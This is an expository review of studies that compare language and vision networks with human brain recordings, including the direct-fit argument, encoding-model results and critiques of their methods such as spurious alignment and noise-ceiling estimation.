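Without the penalty, all pairs of weights that add up to 2 are equally good, so one weight can change as long as the other offsets it. With the penalty, the best pair is about (0.995, 0.995), and any change makes the score worse. Training a large network with such a penalty pushes its weights towards a similar point. In this sense, training can make a network hard to vary even though the family of models it belongs to is easy to vary.

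The result depends on how complexity is measured. If complexity is the length of a full description, deleting a weight that does almost nothing improves the score, and large networks often have many such weights. The myth of Demeter may also meet the definition. Replacing her with another god leaves both the fit and the complexity unchanged, so the myth could still be at a local maximum unless the definition rules out ties.

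Deutsch would object to the comparison, because he defines an explanation as a statement of what exists in reality, how it behaves and how this accounts for what people observe. A list of weights isn't obviously a statement of anything, so a network may be no explanation at all, rather than a bad one like the myth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, hold that networks develop internal mechanisms that compress information about the world and can serve as implicit explanations of what the networks do. If they are right, the reach of a trained network depends on which mechanisms training has produced, and nobody can tell that from the number of its weights.

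## Language models and recordings from the human brain, 2019 to 2026

To test whether a language model has picked up anything the brain also uses, researchers compare the model's embeddings with brain recordings from people hearing or reading the same words. They use the same kind of encoding model as in the vision studies, but test it on held-out words or sentences instead of pictures.

Older language programs gave each word a single list of numbers, called a static embedding. GloVe, a well-known set from 2014, is based on counts of which words occur near each other. It gives "shot" the same numbers whether the word means a photograph or a drink. GPT-2 produces contextual embeddings, which change with the preceding words. The direct-fit argument implies that the brain represents words with a fitted code that depends on context. If so, contextual embeddings should predict brain activity better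 than static embeddings or labels such as "noun" and "verb".

### Which models match the brain best

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three existing sets of brain recordings. In the first, people in an fMRI scanner read short passages one sentence at a time. In the second, patients with ECoG electrodes read sentences one word at a time. In the third, people in an fMRI scanner listened to stories about five minutes long. The fMRI groups were small. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023), which used the same fMRI recordings, lists nine readers in one passage experiment, six in the other, and five listeners for the stories.

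GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version that Hasson and colleagues had discussed, did best overall. It reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on both sets of reading data and 32% on the stories, whereas earlier models had typically reached 30% to 50% at most. But the ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the ECoG sentences and 0.20 for the stories, so a score of 32% on the stories means a correlation of about 0.06. By comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex.

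The pattern across models matters more for direct fit than any single score. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Models that were better at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not tend to match the brain better. The better next-word predictors also predicted more accurately how long 180 people spent reading each word of a story. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. But a correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how well the models matched the brain, and these were ready-made models that also differed in size, design and training text.

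In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) removed differences in training text by training 36 transformers on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. They saved each network at about 100 points during training and compared these saved versions with recordings from 102 Dutch speakers, who had read isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words in an fMRI scanner and again during magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond.

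The better a network predicted words, the better its middle layers matched the brain, with a correlation of 0.81 for fMRI and 0.86 for MEG. All the networks had the same training text, so the choice of text cannot explain this. Accuracy at predicting words also accounted for more of the differences in brain match than the amount of training or any design feature did. These results are better evidence than the comparison of ready-made models for the claim that learning to predict words makes a network more like the brain.

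However, the networks that predicted words most accurately, with 46% correct, matched the brain slightly less well than some weaker ones. The match with fMRI was highest in networks that predicted 32% of words correctly, and the match with MEG was highest in networks that predicted 43%. Caucheteux and King suspect that the most accurate networks had begun to specialise in an objective that differs from the brain's, and that the brain's objective may include predicting stretches longer than one word.

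Aw and colleagues found another reason to doubt that next-word prediction fully explains the match between language models and the brain. They tested 25 models with between 77 million and 33 billion parameters. A model's match with the brain correlated strongly with its size (0.95) and its score on a test of world knowledge (0.81), but less strongly with its skill at predicting the next word (0.54). Training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average. Skill at prediction may therefore partly be a proxy for the knowledge that a large model gains in training. That would be consistent with the direct-fit argument, which depends on many parameters and broad experience, but it would weaken the case that prediction is the objective brains and models share.

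Part of the match does not come from learning. An untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Training improved the scores of the 43 models by 53% on average. Random embeddings of the same length stayed below 15%, so the length of the embeddings alone does not explain the untrained score. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the human cortex may likewise start with a structure that lets children learn language quickly. They compare AI researchers' search for better designs to evolution, or to selective breeding. Hasson and colleagues also accept that evolution helps shape the brain's circuits, so the result is compatible with their theory, but it leaves less of the match for learning to explain.

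In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) tested what kind of training a model needs to match brain activity. He compared 19 models trained on text and three trained on proteins with fMRI recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. The protein models had a similar design and also learned by filling in missing items, but they did not match the recordings. Removing word-order information from the text models lowered their scores by as much as 0.4. The match therefore depends on language in some way. The comparison is a little unfair to the protein models, which had no chance to learn useful representations of English words, so it doesn't show which features of language matter.

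### Before and after the word

The correlation between how well language models predict words and how well they match brain recordings is indirect evidence that people predict words. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for the predictions themselves in brain activity. The team included all three researchers who wrote the direct-fit paper. Nine epilepsy patients with a total of 1,339 electrodes on their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast story without being asked to guess what came next.

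Other volunteers read a transcript of the story one word at a time and guessed each next word. Each of about 5,000 words received 50 guesses, and 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words that more people guessed correctly also tended to be those to which GPT-2 assigned a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation dropped to 0.46 when GPT-2 received only the last two words as context.

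The activity recorded from the patients contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. The brain may have been predicting the word, but activity left over from the previous word could also contain this information, because some words often follow others. Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule out this second explanation by representing each word with random numbers, which contain no information about which words occur together, and by removing pairs of words that occurred more than once. They could still predict the activity before the word, and knowing the coming word improved their predictions over using the previous word alone.

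The most informative cases are those in which GPT-2 predicted the wrong word. An example would be predicting "ocean" when the speaker said "rainforest". Patients' brain activity fitted the embedding of the predicted word before the spoken word began, and that of the spoken word afterwards.

GPT-2 also gives a measure of how surprising each word is:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gave the word)

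GPT-2 gave the word "monkeys" in the story a probability of 0.82, which corresponds to a surprise of 0.29 bits. A word with a probability of 0.01 would carry 6.6 bits. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, brain activity was higher for more surprising words. Researchers already knew of this response, and *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, describes how much simpler models, which estimate probabilities from short runs of words, can predict it too. Goldstein and colleagues added the finding that activity before a word was higher when GPT-2's prediction was more confident.

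They also tested whether the brain's code depends on context. They could predict activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere with GloVe, and at 208 with GPT-2's contextual embeddings. They then swapped the contextual embeddings of different occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey" in the fifth and fiftieth sentences. The predictions became much worse, so the brain's response to "monkey" must differ between sentences in a way that GPT-2's embeddings partly capture.

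The important result for direct fit is that adult brains form expectations and respond when they turn out to be wrong, both of which learning by prediction would require. Hasson and colleagues had argued that prediction could supply feedback without a teacher, and the brain's response to a wrong expectation might carry that feedback. Goldstein and colleagues leave it to future studies to determine whether children's brains use such a signal to adjust their connections.

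### Predicting the response to a word left out

If brains and models both place similar words close together in a space, researchers should be able to use the way some words line up across the two spaces to predict where a new word goes. Tom Mitchell and colleagues did this for single nouns in 2008, using static embeddings and fMRI. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, ran a stricter test using ECoG and words in context.

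Goldstein and colleagues used recordings from three patients who had listened to the monkey podcast and had unusually dense grids of electrodes. Together, the patients had 81 electrodes over the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area and is important for language. The activity at these electrodes around the time of a word gives a list of 81 numbers, which the researchers call the word's "brain embedding". GPT-2 gives 1,600 numbers for the same word, which they condensed to 50.

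The test then went as follows:

1. They picked one occurrence of each different word in the story, 1,100 in all, so that no word could appear in both the fitting and the testing.
2. They divided these words into ten groups of 110, following the order of the story.
3. They fitted a linear regression from GPT-2's numbers to the brain's numbers on nine groups, or 990 words.
4. They used it to predict the brain embeddings of the remaining 110 words, and correlated each prediction with the activity they had measured.
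5. They repeated this until every group had been left out once, and did the whole analysis separately for many moments before and after the start of a word.

The predictions were better than chance in all three patients. They were already better than chance 700 milliseconds before the word began and were best about 200 milliseconds after it began. When the researchers matched the left-out words with the wrong GPT-2 embeddings, the correlation fell to about zero. The researchers also found no significant match in the precentral gyrus, a neighbouring region that controls movement.

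In the main analysis, GPT-2's numbers for a word came only from the words before it, so the numbers for "monkey" represented GPT-2's prediction at that point in the story. The results were similar when the researchers included the word itself. They were also similar when GPT-2 processed each group of 110 words separately, which ruled out information carrying over from the words used for fitting to the left-out words.

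#### Copying the nearest word

A regression could pass this test without placing words very precisely, just by matching each new word to a similar one among the 990. If "baboon" was one of them, and the brain responds similarly to "baboon" and "monkey", then the response to "baboon" would be a fair guess for "monkey".

To check, the researchers took each left-out word and found the word among the 990 whose GPT-2 embedding was most similar. They put that word's embedding into the regression and compared the result with the brain's response to the left-out word. An invented example with one electrode and two numbers per word shows why this is informative. Suppose the regression has learned:

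predicted activity = 2 × first number + 1 × second number

| Embedding put into the regression | Numbers | Predicted activity | Measured activity for "monkey" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monkey" (left out) | 3, 3 | 9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| "Baboon" (used in fitting) | 3, 1 | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

If the model matched the brain only coarsely, the two rows would have about the same error. The second number reduces the error here, so the difference between a monkey and a baboon in the model must correspond to a difference in the brain.

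In the real data, swapping in the nearest word made the predictions significantly worse in every patient, which supports the claim that the two spaces agree in fine detail. The agreement must also largely exist before the regression, because a linear regression cannot bend the model's space.

Goldstein and colleagues tested two alternatives to GPT-2 with the same procedure. GloVe predicted the left-out words better than chance, but less well than GPT-2, and no better than its own nearest-word copies. It beat copying in an easier version of the test, where the nearest word came from the left-out group. The other alternative, which the researchers call a symbolic model, described each word by 75 yes-or-no features, such as its part of speech, prefix and suffix. It also did better than chance, so these features help, but it showed no significant advantage over copying. Adding the features of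 the three preceding words did not improve it.

A list of prefixes and suffixes poorly represents a theory of grammar, because it contains almost nothing about how phrases fit together, which was the subject of Chomsky's argument. Goldstein and colleagues accept that a better symbolic model might do well. They also expect statistical models to learn whatever structure linguists' categories describe, so a close match between GPT-2 and brain recordings doesn't show that those categories are absent from the brain.

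#### What kind of interpolation this is

Goldstein and colleagues describe the predictions as interpolation, which is central to the direct-fit argument. They conclude that the brain, like a language model, "relies on overparameterized optimization to learn the statistical structure of language". The test supports much of this. A direct-fit learner needs a space in which positions between known words are meaningful, and a dictionary of unrelated symbols would not provide one. In 2020 the idea that the brain has such a space for language was mostly an analogy with networks. Predicting the brain's responses to left-out words tested that idea in a way that could have shown it to be wrong.

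But the left-out words were new only to the regression. GPT-2's training text had included "monkey" many times, and the patients had encountered the word many times in their lives. The researchers therefore interpolated between two codes that had already been learned. They did not test whether a brain interpolates to a word it has never heard, and a brain that had acquired its code in another way could have passed the same test.

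The word "interpolation" is also looser here than it was for the sine curve. Like FaceNet's photographs, the 990 words used for fitting are far too few to fill a 50-dimensional space densely, and most left-out words probably lie outside the region they enclose. The regression can still handle those words because it assumes a linear relationship, which continues beyond the data. Its success is evidence that the relationship between the two spaces is close to linear. This is more surprising than successful interpolation between densely sampled words, which would not need such a simple relationship.

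The researchers also ran the test in reverse, using a network to guess the word from brain activity. They scored it by how often the right word ranked above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. The score was 60%, 65% and 67% in the three patients, and 70% with the electrodes combined. So the recordings contain information about individual words, but far from enough to identify them. The study had only three patients, all with epilepsy, so the result needs repeating in more people.

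### A hundred hours of conversation

One professionally produced half-hour story is a narrow sample of language. Nastase and colleagues called in 2020 for studies of the brain in natural settings, and the same research programme later recorded patients around the clock during their stay in a hospital epilepsy unit. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis*, published in 2025, covers about 100 hours of conversation between four patients and their families, friends, doctors and nurses. The patients heard 289,971 words and spoke 230,238.

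The model was Whisper, a network that turns recorded speech into text. Its encoder processes sound, and its decoder produces words. Nobody programmed it with the sounds or word classes that linguists use. The researchers took three embeddings for each word: an acoustic one from where sound enters the encoder, a speech one from the encoder's last layer, and a language one from the decoder. They then counted how many of 644 electrodes recorded activity that each embedding could predict in conversations left out of the fitting.

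| | Acoustic embedding | Speech embedding | Language embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient speaking | 64 | 274 | 154 |
| Patient listening | 46 | 186 | 135 |

Brain activity predicted from Whisper's embeddings had a correlation of about 0.5 with measured activity at the best electrodes. The speech embeddings predicted activity better in areas that handle hearing and mouth movements, and the language embeddings did better in areas such as Broca's, though many areas carried both kinds of information. Before patients spoke, the language embeddings matched their brain activity first and the speech embeddings later, and when they listened the order was reversed. Whisper's embeddings predicted activity better than symbolic models did.

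These results extend the case for direct fit from following a story to taking part in a conversation, including speaking. They also make it less likely that the earlier matches depended on something peculiar to one podcast, since no two conversations were the same, though people in one hospital room over several days often return to the same subjects. However, Whisper is a less natural model of learning than GPT-2 because it was trained on recordings paired with written transcripts, a kind of teaching that children don't get.

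### The order of the layers

Most of these comparisons test whether a model and a brain end up with similar codes, which they could do by quite different routes. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared the routes in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, again using the podcast recordings.

GPT-2 XL passes each word through 48 layers in a fixed order. For each layer, the researchers found when its embeddings best predicted brain activity. If the brain goes through similar stages, deeper layers should match later activity. This held in the inferior frontal gyrus, where the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.85. It was 0.92 in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, two other areas involved in language, although these figures come from only 13 and 6 electrodes. A region close to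 the auditory cortex showed no such order. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2, a later and more capable language model.

These figures are for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. Neighbouring layers also have similar embeddings, so the 48 layers are not 48 independent observations. However, the researchers showed that early and late layers predict some activity that the best middle layer does not, which makes it less likely that the sequence arises only from the other layers' similarity to that one. Anyone reusing the exact figures should check them against the researchers' *Author Correction* of April 2026.

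The finding makes Hasson and colleagues' claim of a family resemblance more specific. Activity in Broca's area seems to change over a few hundred milliseconds in roughly the order in which GPT-2's layers transform a word, though Broca's area has nothing like 48 separate layers. Training GPT-2 to predict text did not require it to copy this order. But any system that builds the meaning of a sentence from its words has to do some things before others, so the task itself could explain part of the agreement.

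### Convergence

The strongest reading of these studies is that brains and language models arrive at the same codes because both learn to predict natural language. On this view, any good predictor must capture the structure of language, so two learners with different materials, wiring and learning rules can still come to represent words in nearly the same way. Goldstein and colleagues similarly reason in the 2024 paper that if people learn this structure from hearing others use language, as models learn it from text, the brain's and the models' representation spaces should converge.

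Caucheteux and King count a network as converging with the brain if its match to brain recordings improves as it gets better at its task. A large network contains so many features that a regression could find some useful ones by luck, but luck would not make the match rise steadily with skill. Their networks did converge by this standard, but the match began to decline among the most skilled ones, so the paper's title says that the convergence is partial.

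*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews other evidence of agreement among people and among models. Researchers can use a language model's contextual embeddings to track a word in the speaker's brain before it is spoken and in the listener's brain afterwards. When speakers of English, Chinese and French hear the same story, their brain activity lies in a common space, which models trained on the three languages also share. As vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model increasingly represent the same things as similar. These findings would not be expected if the representations mainly reflected the peculiarities of one language or one network design.

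The agreement extends to vision. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) compared activity in people's visual areas with a language model's embeddings of captions for the pictures they saw. The embedding of a whole caption matched the brain better than an average of the embeddings of its separate words, so the relations between the things in the picture seem to matter. Embeddings of the adjectives, adverbs and prepositions alone matched very poorly. A model trained only on text could hardly have learned to see, so the most likely explanation is that text and the visual world share a good deal of structure, such as which objects occur together and what they do.

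Some researchers draw a conclusion about whether language is innate. *Brain-AI convergence*, a review from June 2026, contrasts the theory that core language abilities are inborn with recent computational work in which networks learned abilities once thought impossible to learn. The brain recordings add little to this argument about what can be learned, because all the patients and volunteers were adults who had already learned a language.

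Convergence is also hard to use as evidence for direct fit. Transformers process many words in parallel and learn by backpropagation from huge collections of text, while people take in speech one word at a time and learn from much less. If the structure of language leads such different learners to the same code, then finding that code in the brain reveals little about how the brain learned it. A child born with a bias towards phrases might also reach it, only sooner. Recordings from children of different ages would be more informative, since researchers could compare how the code develops in the brain with how it develops in a network during training, including the order in which its parts appear.

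## Objections to the brain evidence and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who compare networks with brains usually infer that a network whose embeddings predict brain activity well must have something important in common with the brain. Critics have disputed this inference since 2022, and some of their results overturn findings that had seemed to support direct fit.

### Sentences from the same passage

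When Schrimpf and colleagues tested their 43 language models, they chose the held-out sentences at random, so they had usually fitted the regression to other sentences from the same short passage. Brain activity changes slowly, especially as fMRI measures it, so two measurements taken seconds apart tend to be similar whatever the person is reading.

An invented example shows how much this can help. One spot in the brain gives the following readings while someone reads two passages:

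| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 (held out) | 5.4 |
| Passage B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The average reading for the other three sentences in passage A is 5.27, close to the held-out reading of 5.2. This prediction uses no information about the words. If researchers hold out all of passage A, the method fails because nothing in passage B indicates that the readings in A are higher.

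Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that works only in this way for *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They extended the study in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). When the test data were chosen at random, the wordless model predicted all three of Schrimpf and colleagues' sets of recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better. It accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passage recordings, over half in the ECoG recordings and nearly everything in the story recordings.

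Hadidi and colleagues then held out whole passages, sentences or stories. The wordless model's score fell to zero, as it had to, while GPT-2 XL still scored above zero. But the most influential findings disappeared. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer matched the brain better. Models like GPT-2, which use only earlier words, no longer consistently beat models that also use later ones. For the passages, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL now matched the brain best, instead of the early and late layers.

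Another weakness of the original regression was that it fitted many weights to few sentences, with no penalty on large weights. For the passages, it fitted 1,600 weights, one for each number in GPT-2 XL's embedding, to at most 384 sentences. Hadidi and colleagues got better predictions by adding a penalty.

According to Hadidi and colleagues, Aw and colleagues also chose their test data at random. Aw and colleagues' finding that larger models and those with more world knowledge match the brain better therefore needs to be checked with whole passages held out for testing.

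### Why an untrained network scores well

The critics next tested how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simple features could account for. For the passages, a sentence's position in its passage, its word count and the GloVe embeddings of its words together accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. For the ECoG sentences, a word's position in its sentence accounted for over 80%. For the stories, position and word rate accounted for nearly everything.

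Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each set of recordings. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights can carry this information. GPT-2 adds a particular list of numbers to its input at each position in the text. Even if these lists are random, sentences in the same position receive the same ones, so their embeddings are similar. The embeddings also reflect sentence length, because the function that each unit applies to its input turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. If each word contributes 0.1 on average, the total is 0.8 for an eight-word sentence and 1.6 for a sixteen-word sentence.

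This removes the best reason for accepting Schrimpf and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-2's design resembles the brain's before any training. It partly helps the case for direct fit, because the untrained network's high score had seemed to leave less for learning to explain. But simple features also account for most of the trained network's score on these recordings.

Other recordings provide stronger evidence that training matters. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that training improved the match in the same brain regions whatever the model's design. They concluded that untrained models benefit mostly from words that occur in both the fitting data and the test data, since the brain responds similarly to a word each time. These findings do not explain why, according to Saxe and colleagues, untrained vision networks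 were only slightly worse than trained ones at predicting most visual regions.

### What the direct-fit side replied

Samuel Nastase, who co-wrote the direct-fit paper, reviewed the critics' preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that they were "unequivocally correct" about certain errors of method but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He checked other studies and found that most had held out continuous stretches of data. These included Caucheteux and King's study and all of his own work with Hasson. The 2024 test with the monkey podcast was stricter still, because no word appeared in both the fitting data and the test data.

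Nastase also pointed out that each of the three reanalysed sets of recordings came from only five to ten people, and two used short passages or isolated sentences. Caucheteux and King found the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it matches brain activity in about 100 people. The critics had looked only at brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words, where position and word rate may predict activity unusually well.

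Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published paper. They limit their conclusions to the three sets of recordings, and among 28 studies of other recordings they found only one that had used random test data. They add that studies with more people and longer, more natural stories often find that models that are better at predicting words also match the brain better.

For the podcast studies, this reply answers the objection about random test data, but not necessarily the objection about position. Few researchers have checked for effects of position, and Hadidi and colleagues suspect that it affects recordings of stories more widely. However, position can be related to meaning. Activity at many of the ECoG electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning builds up, so a model of position alone may predict the brain's response to meaning.

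Parra also defends the match, by showing that it persists with shorter embeddings and different measures of similarity. But his study has six readers and 243 sentences, the same numbers as one of the passage experiments that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed, so he probably used the same recordings. His scores also fell when he removed word-order information from the models, as would be expected if the models were matching a signal related to position.

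### Features that linguists already had names for

If a network's match to brain recordings comes from the meanings of separate words, it is weak evidence about grammar, which was Chomsky's subject. Carina Kauf and colleagues tested where the match comes from, using one of the same fMRI data sets. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language*, an overview of the journal issue that includes their paper, reports that they systematically altered the sentences to find out which features the match depended on. They concluded that it came mainly from word meaning rather than sentence structure. But they also chose their held-out sentences at random, and Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained in the passage recordings and over 80% of what a model of syntax explained. These recordings are therefore poor evidence for deciding between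 meaning and grammar.

A study of the podcast recordings provides better evidence about speech. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025; published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in October 2026) compares three speech networks, including Whisper, with six sets of interpretable features. Three describe the sound and whether anyone is speaking, and the other three describe each word's speech sounds, grammatical role and meaning.

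To measure the overlap, they fitted one regression with the network, one with the features and one with both. Suppose the network explains 10% of the variance in an electrode's activity, the features 9% and both together 12%. The shared part is then:

10% + 9% − 12% = 7%

The features would account for 70% of what the network explains, and the network would add 3% that the features miss. In the real data, the features accounted for over 95% of what the earliest layers explained and over 75% of what the latest layers explained. The part that only the networks explained was larger in later layers and in larger networks, and was concentrated in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, which process the more abstract aspects of speech.

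Language models may be similar. In *Open reviews* (2026), Nastase discusses a study in which Singh, Antonello and colleagues described stories using the answers to 35 plain questions. These answers predicted fMRI activity about as well as a language model's much longer embeddings.

Hasson and colleagues distrust descriptions of the brain that use simple, interpretable variables, but these results suggest that such variables describe its response to speech better than Hasson's group expected. However, the features of meaning came from AI rather than a short set of rules. Shimizu and colleagues asked GPT-4, a large language model, 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it expressed personal values, and Singh and colleagues also used AI to answer their questions. The studies therefore show that people can name much of what the brain represents, but not that anyone can compute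 it without a large fitted model.

### Predicting words or translating into German

Even where better word predictors match brain recordings better, the brain's own objective may not be to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts, then compared 97 sets of embeddings from different layers of language models, translation programs and other language software. Embeddings that predicted the next word better also matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85.

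They then measured how useful each set was for reconstructing the other 96, and this usefulness correlated with the match to the brain just as strongly, at 0.86. They also measured how well each set could reconstruct the embeddings of an English-to-German translation program, and this too correlated highly with the match to the brain, at 0.78. If the correlation with prediction showed that the brain's objective is to predict, this one would show that the listeners were learning to translate into German, which none of them spoke fluently.

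Antonello and Huth suggest that many tasks besides predicting words lead a network to learn useful features of language, and that these features help predict brain activity whichever task produced them. In support, they found that GPT-2's match to the brain peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the network, although its last layers are the best at predicting the next word. In the 12-layer version, the last layer explained no brain activity beyond what the ninth already explained.

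The evidence from layers is weaker than the evidence from translation, because a brain could learn by predicting words without keeping its predictions in a form that resembles GPT-2's last layer, or it could predict ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth accept these possibilities but object that they make the theory hard to test. They don't regard their results as evidence against prediction in the brain.

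Direct fit can survive this objection because it requires only a useful objective, not next-word prediction in particular. But the theory becomes vaguer if it doesn't specify the objective. The same objection applies to Caucheteux and King's comparison of networks at different points in training, since a network gains many kinds of features as it gets better at predicting words.

The signals that Goldstein and colleagues recorded before a word began seemed more direct evidence of prediction. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) returns to the rival explanation that such signals are activity left over from earlier words. For example, the embedding of "pepper" in "salt and pepper" resembles that of "salt", so it may predict activity left over from "salt" even if the listener never anticipates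 "pepper".

The study's reviewers replied that Goldstein and colleagues had already removed this overlap from the embeddings and still found their main results. They added that a possible cause of the signals need not be their only cause. Antonello (2026) takes the objection seriously in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*. How much true prediction these signals contain is still unsettled. The objection doesn't affect the separate finding that the brain responds more strongly to surprising words, because that response comes after the word has begun.

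### Vision under controlled tests

The dispute about vision is mostly over which experiments can show that a network works like a person. In 2022, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues criticised researchers in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* for scoring networks on large mixtures of images. The images differ in shape, colour, texture and much else, so a good score doesn't show which of these the network relies on. Faces, for example, tend to share colour and texture as well as shape, so a network could match the brain's response to faces by using texture even if the brain relies on shape.

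A controlled experiment changes one thing at a time. For example, to find out how much shape matters, researchers can compare how well people recognise photographs and line drawings of the same objects, then run the same test on a network. Some of the studies behind Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the visual brain, made such comparisons, but Brain-Score discards this information by averaging over the conditions. Bowers and colleagues reviewed controlled experiments and concluded that networks explained almost none of the psychological findings about how people see.

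Over 20 commentaries appeared with the article. Several commentators thought Bowers and colleagues wanted to abandon large networks, and Love and Mok accused them of nostalgia for toy models of toy problems. Others argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process photographs, which older psychological models cannot do.

Bowers and colleagues answered in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They had listed further work on large networks first among their recommended approaches, but they denied that a model has to recognise photographs to be useful. JIM, a small network, handles only simple line drawings, yet it accounts for people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged. According to Bowers and colleagues, large networks don't represent this arrangement even when trained to do so.

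The commentators also reported findings that challenge both sides. Yamins and colleagues had found in 2014 that networks that recognised objects better also predicted neural responses better. Two groups of commentators, Hermann and colleagues and Linsley and Serre, noted that this trend had recently reversed, with networks that are better at recognising objects scoring lower on Brain-Score. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam reported that networks match the human visual cortex much less closely when the objects are unfamiliar. In favour of networks, Wichmann and colleagues pointed to a network trained on four billion images that behaved much more like people.

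Hasson and colleagues could have suggested most of the remedies the commentators proposed, such as images closer to what people see in daily life and objectives that involve action as well as naming objects. Direct fit implies that a network trained on the wrong data for the wrong purpose will differ from a person, so the failures of current networks don't refute it. But if its supporters blame the training every time a network fails, no failure can count against the theory. A network that still failed after training with lifelike experience and objectives would be much stronger evidence against it.

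Jenelle Feather and colleagues ran another kind of controlled test using model metamers, which are artificial images or sounds generated to produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound. When they matched late layers, people often could not recognise the metamers, and other networks often failed to recognise them too. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not close the gap between people and the networks. How well a network matched brain recordings was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were.

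Just as many different pairs of weights add up to 2, many networks can fit the same photographs equally well and still treat unusual images very differently. Good performance on natural images therefore can't establish that a network has learned to ignore the same differences that people ignore.

### Where a language model loses track of a story

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, looked for the sentences for which GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity worst. They used MEG recordings of people reading chapters of *Harry Potter* and tested the model on continuous held-out stretches. They then used another language model to generate descriptions of how the 100 worst-predicted sentences differed from 100 that GPT-2 XL predicted well.

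Many of the leading descriptions were about emotion, conflict and body language, and one was about characters interacting with their surroundings. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL lacked social and physical knowledge. After extra training in these areas, language models matched the brain better. This fits the direct-fit idea that missing experience leaves gaps in ability.

However, the description "involve complex sentence structures or grammar" came second on the list, and the researchers did not pursue it. The evidence from a second set of recordings was also weak, because it came from one person listening to stories and only one of its ten leading descriptions was statistically significant.

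### How good is the ruler?

Critics have also questioned the scores themselves, starting with the noise ceiling. If researchers average n repetitions of a stimulus, and the signal is the part of the response that stays the same, the ceiling on the correlation is:

ceiling = √(signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ n))

With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the noise ceiling is 0.45 for one recording and 0.71 for the average of four. Researchers cannot observe the signal without the noise, so they must estimate the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual methods underestimate it in various situations. Schrimpf, whose 2021 study introduced one of these methods, helped lead the 2026 study.

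Underestimating the ceiling makes a model look better than it is. If the true ceiling is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4, a model with a correlation of 0.4 seems to explain everything it could, when it has reached only 80% of the ceiling. Maier and colleagues also discuss the common mistake of using a recording's consistency, measured by correlating two halves of the data, as the ceiling on a model's correlation. Consistency limits the share of variance that a model can explain, so the ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the consistency. If the consistency is 0.25, a model can reach a correlation of 0.5, so using 0.25 as the ceiling doubles the model's score.

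Rankings of models are no more secure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that the ranking of vision models depends on the similarity measure researchers choose. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether such comparisons can identify the right model when it is already known. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which picture was the odd one out, then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements. The model that best fitted these artificial judgements was not always the one that had produced them, because a flexible regression can make the wrong model fit best.

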